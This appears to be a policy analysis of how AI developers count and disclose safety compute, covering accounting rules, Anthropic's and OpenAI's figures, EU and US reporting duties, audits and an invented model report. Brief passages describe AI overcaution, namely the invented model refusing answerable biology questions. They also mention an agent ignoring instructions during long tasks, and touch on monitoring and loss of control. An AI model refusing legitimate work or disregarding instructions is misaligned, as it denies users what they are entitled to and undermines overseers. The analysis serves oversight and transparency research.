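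Dean and Larsen describe the exempt category, non-capabilities R&D, more loosely, as work with "minimal capabilities externalities". This apparently allows a small side effect on capabilities. A literal reading of "any positive effect" would exempt very little, and "minimal" needs a threshold. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from exempt compute.

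This answer is reasonable for a limit on capability compute but poor for a safety figure. In their example, capabilities R&D takes 64 per cent of a company's compute and other R&D takes 4 per cent. Moving 4 percentage points of borderline work from capabilities R&D to other R&D would reduce the capabilities figure by a sixteenth and double the figure for other R&D.

### Preference tuning, refusal training and red-team testing

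Both proposals would very likely class preference tuning as capability work. It makes models more useful, which is enough to make it capability work for Dean and Larsen. Under the other proposal, a broad programme of training on human preferences would be hard to describe as a narrow safety activity. The compute would not count as safety work even for a company that considers preference tuning its main alignment effort.

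Whether refusal training counts as safety work depends on how the company organises it. A separate run on refusals, like the ones in the "Safety Tax" experiments, tends to lower capability or leave it unchanged, so both schemes should exempt it. But Dean and Larsen classify whole jobs. If a developer mixes refusals into general post-training, as the Olmo 3 team did with its safety prompts, the safety prompts count as capability work because the job as a whole improves capability.

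A company could report a larger safety figure by taking the same prompts out of the mix and training on them separately at the end. This might make the model worse, since the largest measured capability losses come from separate runs with no other data to protect the model's abilities. The accounting rule would then encourage a worse way of training. Classifying compute by tokens within a job would remove this incentive, but it would require more detailed logs.

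In red-team testing, people or other models attack a model to find its failings. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, which they divide according to whether the work has significant effects on capability. Testing whether a finished model will help someone make a weapon should be exempt under both schemes. The classification is less clear once the company uses the results. The testing still serves safety if the company uses the successful attacks to train the model to refuse. But if the tests show that an agent ignores instructions during long tasks, and the company trains a more reliable agent on those failures, the testing has contributed to capability.

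Whoever classifies the test therefore has to know what happened afterwards, possibly months later. For human red teams, the classification barely changes the reported safety compute, because typing attacks by hand uses hardly any. Automated red-teaming can involve millions of attempts, so the classification could change the figure more.

### One ledger, several percentages

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented ledger for an AI company. The blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also shows the company after it has moved compute away from capabilities R&D. The figures are percentages of the company's total compute.

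| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the output also used in training | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Other R&D | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The 1 per cent in the second column is inferred by subtracting the 19 per cent for capabilities R&D from the 20 per cent total for capabilities.

Before the change, other R&D is 4 per cent of all compute, 4.3 per cent of the compute in use (7 per cent is idle), and 5.9 per cent of R&D compute (4 out of 68). Adding the safeguard classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8 per cent. A company could describe any of these figures as its safety share, and the largest is twice the smallest.

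None of these categories isolates the compute used for safety fine-tuning. The classifiers are external safeguards, other R&D may include product development as well as safety research, and much of the safety fine-tuning may be in the 64 per cent, mixed into general training jobs. Some safety work is also hard to categorise. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its own training runs could go with the classifiers or with other R&D, depending on how broadly one reads the definitions.

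The choice of denominator matters even more when a company reports a change. Between the two columns, other R&D nearly triples as a share of all compute, from 4 to 11 per cent. As a share of R&D compute, it grows more than sixfold, from 5.9 to 36.7 per cent, because capabilities R&D has shrunk. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues argued that companies should spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. If other R&D were all safety research, and spending were proportional to compute, the company would now meet that target with 11 per cent of its total compute.

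The classifiers' share also rises from 4 to 11 per cent, but customer use has grown about as fast. In both columns, the company uses about one unit of compute on classifiers for every five it uses to serve customers. A safety share that includes classifiers can therefore rise just because a company has more customers to screen.

### Who gave up the compute

A safety share doesn't show what the company gave up to provide it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, so any increase for safety has to come from the other two. The lab starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and is working towards AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets.

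The table shows two ways of raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent. The first two rows are Gan's, and the last follows from the model's formulas.

| | Safety | Capability research | Customers | Months to the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 5% | 50% | 45% | 18.0 |
| Customers give up compute | 14.8% | 50% | 35.2% | 18.0 |
| Capability research gives up compute | 14.8% | 40.2% | 45% | 19.2 |

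Labs in the last two rows would report the same safety share. In one case, every new capability arrives on the original date, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their service over the period. In the other, customers keep their share of the compute but wait longer for better models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability.

Whether to take compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends largely on how many of the research chips customers could use once that research ends. If they could use most of them, delaying the chips' release would lose a lot of value, and Gan finds it better to take the compute from customers now. If they couldn't, capability research should contribute too. The exact results depend on assumed risks, including a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI at the starting shares, so they are better as illustrations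 than as forecasts.

The starting shares also use different denominators. Gan sets safety at 5 per cent of all compute and lists beside it Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent, which is a share of research compute. Gan's 5 per cent would be about 9 per cent of research compute.

Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how much compute goes to each use and enforce the split, but acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. A real company could also reach 14.8 per cent by reclassifying dual-purpose work it was already doing, without taking any compute from its customers or capability researchers.

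## What companies have disclosed about safety compute and spending

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that, by its own estimate, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July. For R&D driven by AI, the safety share was about 12 per cent.

### What the 6 per cent counts

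Anthropic's figure is the share of its R&D compute that it classed as safety work, so it excludes the compute used to serve Claude to customers. Outsiders can't yet check either the total or the safety portion. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor figures like these with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could verify it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Outsiders can verify total compute because chips have to be bought or rented and draw a lot of power. The share used for safety is much harder to verify, because training a model to refuse can look identical from outside to training it to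 program on the same chips.

The share therefore depends on how Anthropic classified dual-purpose work. According to Soni's report for Reuters, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and considers its figures conservative for this reason. As described, the rule applies only when the two contributions are equal, so work that mainly serves safety but also helps capability somewhat presumably counts entirely as safety. Dean and Larsen would class that work as capability work.

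Suppose that out of 100 units of R&D compute, 3 go to work that serves only safety, 3 to work that mainly serves safety, 4 to work that serves safety and capability equally, and 90 to work that mainly or only serves capability. Anthropic's apparent rule counts the first two groups, which gives a safety share of 6 per cent. Including the third group would give 10 per cent, and counting only the first would give 3 per cent. Anthropic's figure is therefore conservative compared with the first alternative but not with the second.

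A low share of compute also doesn't necessarily mean little effort on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Reading transcripts for signs of deception for a month uses almost no compute, while a single large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A company could have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses 6 per cent of its compute.

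The 6 per cent is a poor guide to the compute used for safety fine-tuning. Much of the safety work it covers probably never changes the weights of a released model, and Anthropic may count safety examples mixed into general post-training as capability work. Safety fine-tuning could therefore use more or less compute than the 6 per cent, though it probably uses much less. Training on Olmo 3's safety prompts took roughly 0.1 per cent of the hours available on its cluster. If Anthropic's proportion were similar, safety fine-tuning would be about a sixtieth of the 6 per cent.

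### Three readings of the 12 per cent

News reports disagree about the second figure.

| | What the 12 per cent measures |
|---|---|
| Reuters, Mint, Business Today | Safety work's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D |
| Bloomberg | The top of a range for "safety monitoring", as a share of the company's computing resources |
| EconoTimes | AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute |

The first reading is almost certainly right. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the 6 per cent for safety, then says that "the share was about 12%" for AI-driven R&D. Soni and Business Today read it the same way. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, fits this reading in one respect, since it says that the share varied with the type of research.

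Ghaffary's version has two other errors. It describes the shares as portions of Anthropic's computing resources, which a reader would take to include the chips that serve customers. It also describes the compute as going to safety monitoring, but Anthropic reports on the monitoring of its agents under a separate heading from the allocation of compute. The 6 per cent may include monitoring, but safety work is a much wider category.

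EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) appeared five weeks after the others and gave the figures an entirely different meaning. By its account, AI-driven research used 12 per cent of R&D compute, and nobody outside would know how much of that was for safety. The article also suggests why Anthropic might have separated out AI-driven research, since the uses discussed for such figures included reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

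On the correct reading, the two figures together imply something that neither shows alone. Let a be the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven research, and s the safety share of everything else. Then

0.06 = 0.12a + s(1 − a)

If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, safety work used 4 per cent of the rest. If AI-driven research used half, safety work used none of the rest, which is hard to believe, so the share used by AI-driven research was probably well below half. Anthropic's better-known figure, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its R&D, can't be used for this share because it measures work in August, not compute in July.

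Safety researchers may hand more of their experiments to agents, which would explain why the safety share is twice as high where AI directs the work. Another possibility is that people still direct the largest training runs, which count as capability work and use so much compute that they lower the safety share outside AI-driven research. In that case, the gap would mostly reflect how much compute pretraining uses, and would not be evidence that AI-driven research gives safety a higher priority.

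### What one week can show

A week is a short sample because a developer's use of chips is uneven. Suppose safety work takes 6 units of compute every week. During a big pretraining run, total R&D compute is 100 units a week and the safety share is 6 per cent. When the run ends and the total falls to 50, the share doubles to 12 per cent, even though safety work still takes 6 units.

Safety work peaks just before a release, when much of the testing happens. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July, so the sampled week may have included more testing than usual, or may have just missed the peak.

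The July figure is also probably out of date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January and is moving staff to safety and security projects. Both changes could raise the safety share. The delay would raise it even with no change in safety work if the chips reserved for pretraining sat idle or went to customers. The delay would have no effect if those chips went to other capability experiments.

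The figure of about 6 per cent covers only one week of July, so quoting it as Anthropic's annual safety budget, or comparing it with another company's figure for a whole year, would be a mistake. According to Mint, Anthropic intends to publish these measurements regularly, and a series of them would solve much of this problem.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI called this problem superalignment and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it.

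That wording is easily mistaken for a fifth of the company's compute. The words "to date" fix the denominator at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge shrinks in relation to the company as it acquires more chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate from 100 units in the first year, and the team had a fifth of the original chips throughout, its share would have fallen like this:

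| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute | The team's compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Third | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

Over the four years, the team would have received 2 per cent of the total. The pledge could also mean a single allowance of 20 units for the whole period, or 0.5 per cent. On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team a small and falling share of its compute.

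By most accounts, the team didn't receive even the compute it was promised. It lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's public complaint makes the general claim credible, but OpenAI published no record of what the team used, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

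OpenAI responded by describing the commitment differently. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to such efforts.

The second version of the promise changed both the numerator and the denominator. The new denominator seems to be the company's compute as it grows, which makes the promise far more demanding. But the new numerator, "safety efforts across the entire company", covers far more than the work of one research team. It could include filters, monitoring, red-team testing and perhaps preference tuning. Without a published rule and a log, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept this version of the promise.

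OpenAI's monitoring system also has an overhead of 20 per cent, but that is 20 per cent of the inference being monitored, and the matching figures have caused further confusion. Xataka's Spanish article *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains this correctly, but its headline says AI companies already devote 20 per cent of their resources to alignment problems.

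OpenAI has also begun to publish figures about its research. *Research acceleration* (2026), from 6 September, concentrates on how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and reports that the researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. It says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says the company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

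One of OpenAI's reasons for building that system is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. This is a reasonable argument for the project, but it would make a very large programme dual-purpose, and whether its compute counted towards the 20 per cent would depend on the accounting rule.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

The main cost categories in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, don't give a dollar figure for safety spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes three categories: the cost of serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under R&D, while the filters that check customers' requests probably fall under the cost of serving them.

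The filing helps put the 6 per cent in proportion. The table gives compute and infrastructure spending in billions of dollars. The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workloads | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

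If safety work took 6 per cent of the amount in the last row throughout the first half of 2026, it used about $360 million of compute. That would be 4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute bill and a little over 2 per cent of its $16.29 billion revenue. It would also be about half of the company's operating loss for the same six months, which The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives as $693 million.

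The estimate is rough because it applies data from one week in July to the previous six months and assumes that safety work runs on chips of average cost. Internal use also includes work other than AI research, such as Claude helping the sales staff. Anthropic told investors that it treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

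Spending has risen steeply since. According to Josh You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which includes the sampled week. If about two thirds of that still went to research and internal use, 6 per cent of that portion would be roughly $400 million for the quarter, or $30 million for the week.

Safety spending can rise sharply even when its percentage share stays constant. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If the safety share had been 6 per cent in both periods, spending on safety compute would have risen from about $70 million to about $360 million. If the share had instead halved, from 12 per cent to 6, safety spending would still have grown two and a half times, so critics could accurately cite a falling share and the company a rising budget.

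The accounting cost of safety compute may also understate its full cost to the company. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so chips used for safety research could have been earning money. In the first half of 2026, the company took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, moving $360 million of compute from safety to customers would have brought in about $2.4 billion. The true figure would surely be lower, because the next customers in line may pay less than the average one and some research chips may not suit the work. The same calculation applies to capability research, which uses far more of the chips.

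Companies write a prospectus for investors, and this affects what they emphasise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic uses its prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The September measurements were for the public and governments, who are more likely to be reassured by evidence of safety spending. The two documents can leave different impressions even if both are accurate.

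The figures Denain and Wu took from Chinese companies' filings are also totals for all research. Business Today reports that Anthropic suggested other developers regularly publish comparable measurements, but admitted that no standard method exists. Without one, a rival that reported 10 per cent might be doing more safety work than Anthropic, or might only be counting ties differently.

### Counting staff and papers instead

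Where compute figures are missing, people sometimes count safety staff instead. Headcounts capture research that depends more on expertise than on chips, and outsiders can do some of the counting. Glass.ai, a data company, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or at most 3.4 per cent. The companies objected to the count.

Any count of safety staff depends on who qualifies. An engineer who builds reinforcement learning software may spend a third of the year on refusals without having "safety" in their job title, while a policy specialist in a safety department may never work on a model. Contractors who write and rank answers usually aren't counted as employees, though InstructGPT depended on about 40 of them. Safety's share of staff also depends on total headcount, so hiring a thousand salespeople lowers it even if the number of safety researchers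 stays the same.

Anthropic's recent transfers show how much safety headcounts can change. Mathur reports that the company had already shifted dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people is more than a quarter of Glass.ai's total for four companies. The figure may be high partly because it reflects a broader definition of safety work. The projects cover alignment, monitoring, safeguards and security, which includes protecting model weights from theft and replacing software from outside suppliers. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Hardly any of this work is safety fine-tuning, though all of it may make AI safer.

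Moving staff from capability work to safety is fairly good evidence that a company's priorities have changed. In one respect it is better evidence than the percentage of compute used for safety, because a company can raise that percentage by relabelling existing work, while moving an experienced engineer off pretraining takes something away from capability work. How much it takes away depends on whether the company hires replacements.

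Publication counts are the easiest measure for outsiders to compile and probably the least informative about cost. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. The results show which problems the companies were publishing on, but not how much they spent, because companies keep some work secret and papers differ enormously in the resources they need. For example, each of the two main training runs in the "Safety Tax" experiments took 2 GPU-hours or less, but a paper that used a thousand times as much would still count as one paper.

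## What reporting rules ask for, and what a checkable report would contain

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI requires a company to report how much compute it used for safety fine-tuning, or how capable its model was before and after that training. The EU comes closest. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies its code of practice includes a confidential figure for total training compute. Of two outside indexes that grade companies, the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks how a company divides compute among its teams, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has no indicator for compute.

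| | Total training compute | Post-training compute | Safety compute | Capability before and after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Yes, for regulators | No | No | No |
| Model Documentation Form | Yes, for regulators | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, only as a threshold | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only as a threshold | No | No | No |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
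| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Yes | If it has its own team | If it has its own team | No |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | No | No | No | No |

### One number for the EU

Under Annex XI of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document, among other things, the compute, time and energy used in training. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a systemic risk, must also describe how they adapted the model, including by alignment and fine-tuning. The description doesn't have to include figures, so a provider can comply without separating safety training from other training.

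The form turns the annex into fields for providers to complete. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, present it as a single place to compile what the law requires. The Commission's AI Office can ask for total training compute to two significant figures, and for training time in calendar days and chip-days. National authorities get only the order of magnitude. The provider also describes the main stages of training, with a recommended length of 400 words, but the form has no field for the compute used in each stage.

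Readers can learn little about safety fine-tuning from a single compute total. The form's example entry is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If safety fine-tuning took a thousandth of that, or 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, rounding the total to two significant figures could introduce an error about twenty times as large. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines allow providers' estimates to be off by 30 per cent, which here is 300 times the compute used for safety fine-tuning.

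Under the same guidelines, providers must count all compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, so refusal training counts, even though the Act refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities. Providers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they threw away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

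Developers may leave evaluations, red-team testing, reward model training, and experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned from them out of the compute they report. These exclusions make sense for a threshold meant to identify powerful models, but they leave a serious gap in a figure for safety compute because they remove much of what a developer does to make a model safe.

Providers may calculate the total from tokens or from chip-hours, using the formulas given earlier. In its examples of the chip-hour method, the Commission assumes that chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed. This is reasonable for pretraining, but one developer reported well under 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. At that rate, the Commission's assumption would overstate the FLOP at least fivefold.

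Companies that follow the code's safety chapter come closer to a before-and-after comparison, because they have to compare a model's systemic risks with and without its safeguards. Their evaluation teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. But these tests concern dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The code doesn't require companies to run ordinary mathematics and coding tests on both versions, although a company that already has both could do so.

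Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's documentation duties are mandatory. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

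The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the office can ask for any additional information it needs to check compliance, and a company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The office could therefore probably ask how much compute a company used at each training stage, if it could show why it needed the figures, but the answer would stay confidential.

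### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to estimate its compute to know whether the law applies, but doesn't have to publish the estimate. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

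New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't require a safety compute figure either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would turn the two states' approach into federal law and permanently override their laws. He lists its main elements as safety frameworks, model reports, reports on risks from internal use and incident reports. The model reports would be a natural place for the figures discussed here, if the regulator chose to ask for them.

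The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists without learning how many chips it has, so whether the auditors look at compute will depend largely on those standards.

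### What the indexes reward

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies credit for disclosing the compute used in the final training run, the total compute including R&D, and how compute was divided among the teams that built the model. A company that declines to answer only loses a point. To get credit for the division among teams, a company with a safety team would have to disclose that team's share. That share could still leave out most safety fine-tuning, because safety prompts mixed into general post-training would use the post-training team's compute.

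The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Several indicators use safety benchmarks, which measure how well a model behaves but not how much capability it lost or how much compute the safety training used. A company that made its model safer but halved its mathematical ability would still score higher on those benchmarks. The index also covers safety research, but not how much companies spend on it.

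Its reviewers complained that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their commercial conduct, which makes their stated commitments a poor guide to what they do. Audited spending figures would help with this problem.

### How an outsider could check the compute

Requiring developers to report a figure is easier than checking it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or soon, through audits, tamper-resistant software records or hardware features. Allocation here means the split between training and serving users, which is easier to verify than the split between safety and capability.

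Dean and Larsen have the most detailed proposal for doing that, which starts from the workload log described earlier. A third-party auditor would verify the company's breakdown. The company would publish it as often as every two weeks, with its method, the rates it used to convert between types of chip, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

The company would also describe about 30 projects from the category that doesn't count as capability work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Outsiders could then judge for themselves whether the projects belong there. If a share p of the compute in that category is in the wrong place, the chance that at least one of 30 draws lands on it is

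1 − (1 − p)³⁰

The chance of catching a company that misplaces a tenth of the compute is 96 per cent. For a fiftieth, it is 45 per cent, though repeated disclosures would probably catch a practice that went on for a year. Both figures depend on readers recognising a misplaced project when they see one. If the descriptions are so vague that readers recognise only one in five, the chance of catching a company that misplaces a tenth falls to 45 per cent.

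Sampling can't find work that is missing from the log. Dean and Larsen worry most about capability work filed under another heading and compute used outside the company. Outside compute can go unlogged without any intent to hide it, since a developer that buys training data doesn't log the supplier's chips. Leaving it out also inflates the safety share. If a developer moved 12 units of capability work to a contractor, its safety share would rise from 4 units in 68 to 4 in 56, or from 5.9 to 7.1 per cent, with no change in safety work.

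Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would show the number of tokens but not the text. An auditor would need another way to establish that this traffic came from customers.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, since a company ordered to cut its capability work would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even with that incentive to cheat. This estimate also depends on the company and the auditor agreeing about what counts as capability work.

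An error of 6 per cent is small enough for only some purposes. In the invented ledger, capability work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and an error of 6 percentage points would not obscure that cut. The same error would make the ledger's 4 per cent figure for other R&D meaningless. If the error is instead 6 per cent of each figure, both the cut and the 4 per cent figure would still be meaningful. A safety disclosure needs to state the error rate for the safety category itself.

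Penalties for false statements would partly make up for what auditors can't check. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, then moving the disclosure to financial filings or another channel with real liability. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute in half a year, so the fine alone would hardly deter it.

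Financial filings carry heavier penalties, because investors can sue and the securities regulator can act. However, the rules for filings mostly concern facts that would matter to an investor, and an error in a safety share of 1 or 2 per cent might not matter enough. Dean and Larsen expect a benefit inside the company that is probably more dependable, because an executive who has to sign the figure will want somebody to check it first.

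Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and little information about how a model was developed.

Capability loss is in one way easier to audit than compute, because an auditor can test both versions of a model on a secret set of questions without seeing any training data. But the auditor still needs the training records to confirm that the versions differ only in their safety training.

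### A model report, field by field

The entries below are for Heron, an invented model, and all the figures are invented too. The first part identifies what the developer compared.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released version | Final weights, tested with external filters off |
| Reference model | Same base model and post-training, without the safety examples |
| Control run | Same again, with harmless examples of equal number, length and format in place of the safety examples |
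| Training runs | One per version |
| Settings | Same prompts and tools, limit of 64,000 tokens per answer |
| Questions | 2,000 new ones per test, each answered ten times |
| Answers cut off | Under 0.5% for every version |
| Harmful replies | Reference 38%, control 37%, released 1% |

The developer should also record a hash of each version, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The *Model Documentation Form* suggests using a hash to prove a released model's identity. A hash would also let an auditor confirm later that the stored reference model is the one that produced the published scores.

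The margins are 95 per cent intervals for paired differences in score, calculated using Miller's assumptions about how difficult the questions are and how closely two versions agree.

| | Reference | Control | Released | Released minus reference | Refused by released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 | −0.6 ± 1.7 | 0% |
| Programming | 71.5 | 70.7 | 69.0 | −2.5 ± 1.7 | 0.4% |
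| Biology | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.4 | −4.6 ± 1.7 | 5.0% |

In mathematics, the loss could be zero and is very unlikely to exceed 2.3 points. In programming, the loss is real. The control run lost 0.8 points there without any safety examples, which leaves 1.7 points attributable to the content of those examples. The margin of error on that 1.7 is just as large, so the developer should not rely heavily on this division of the loss.

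Biology had the largest loss, 4.6 points, mostly because of refusals. The released version refused 100 of the 2,000 questions every time. The reference model refused none and answered those 100 correctly in 85 per cent of its attempts, so the refusals account for 4.25 points of the loss. Heron retains about as much biology knowledge as before, but biologists can't access some of it.

Scores with the filters switched on belong in a separate table, because the external safeguards cause any further drop. The developer trained each version only once, so the figures apply to Heron and not to the training recipe in general.

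Compute makes up the last part, in thousands of GPU-hours, with every chip converted to the equivalent in Nvidia H100s.

| | All purposes | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,000 | 0 |
| Supervised post-training | 200 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,800 | 84 |
| Trial and discarded runs | 9,000 | 180 |
| Generating training data | 700 | 28 |
| Training reward models | 100 | 20 |
| Testing | 1,200 | 80 |
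| Total | 34,000 | 400 |

The rest of the compute section explains how to read the table.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allocation rule | Training runs and data by share of tokens; reward models and tests by stated purpose |
| Work with two purposes | 300 thousand GPU-hours of testing, counted as capability |
| Denominator | All R&D compute for Heron, 34 million GPU-hours |
| Left out | Filters and monitors, general safety research, serving customers |
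| Outside compute | 3 billion tokens of training data bought from another company's model |
| Human work | 40,000 hours of writing and ranking answers |
| Measurement | 5.9 million GPU-hours for the reference and control runs |

Safety work used 1.2 per cent of Heron's R&D compute under the stated rule. A reader who counts the dual-purpose tests as safety work can add them and get 2.1 per cent. A reader who wants only the final training runs can divide 92 by 23,000 and get 0.4 per cent. The developer doesn't have to defend any one figure as the true one, because the table has the data for all three.

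A developer can also check the allocation rule against the reference run. By share of tokens, safety accounts for 92 thousand GPU-hours of the final post-training. If the version without safety examples finished post-training in 2,925 thousand GPU-hours instead of 3,000 thousand, adding safety took only 75 thousand. A developer that trains a reference model to measure lost capability can get this second figure from its logs without using more compute.

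Under the European Commission's guidelines, Heron's developer would count the final runs and the generation of private training data, and could leave out everything else. The reported total would include 23.7 million of the 34 million GPU-hours used to develop the model (70 per cent), but only 120 thousand of the 400 thousand used for safety (30 per cent).

### Objections to publishing

The most concrete objection is expense. Heron's reference and control runs took 5.9 million GPU-hours, or about $12 million at $2 an hour. All the safety work in the table cost $800,000 at the same rate, so measuring the side effects of safety training took about fifteen times as much compute as the safety work. A company short of chips would object, and some safety researchers might too, because they could use the chips for their own work.

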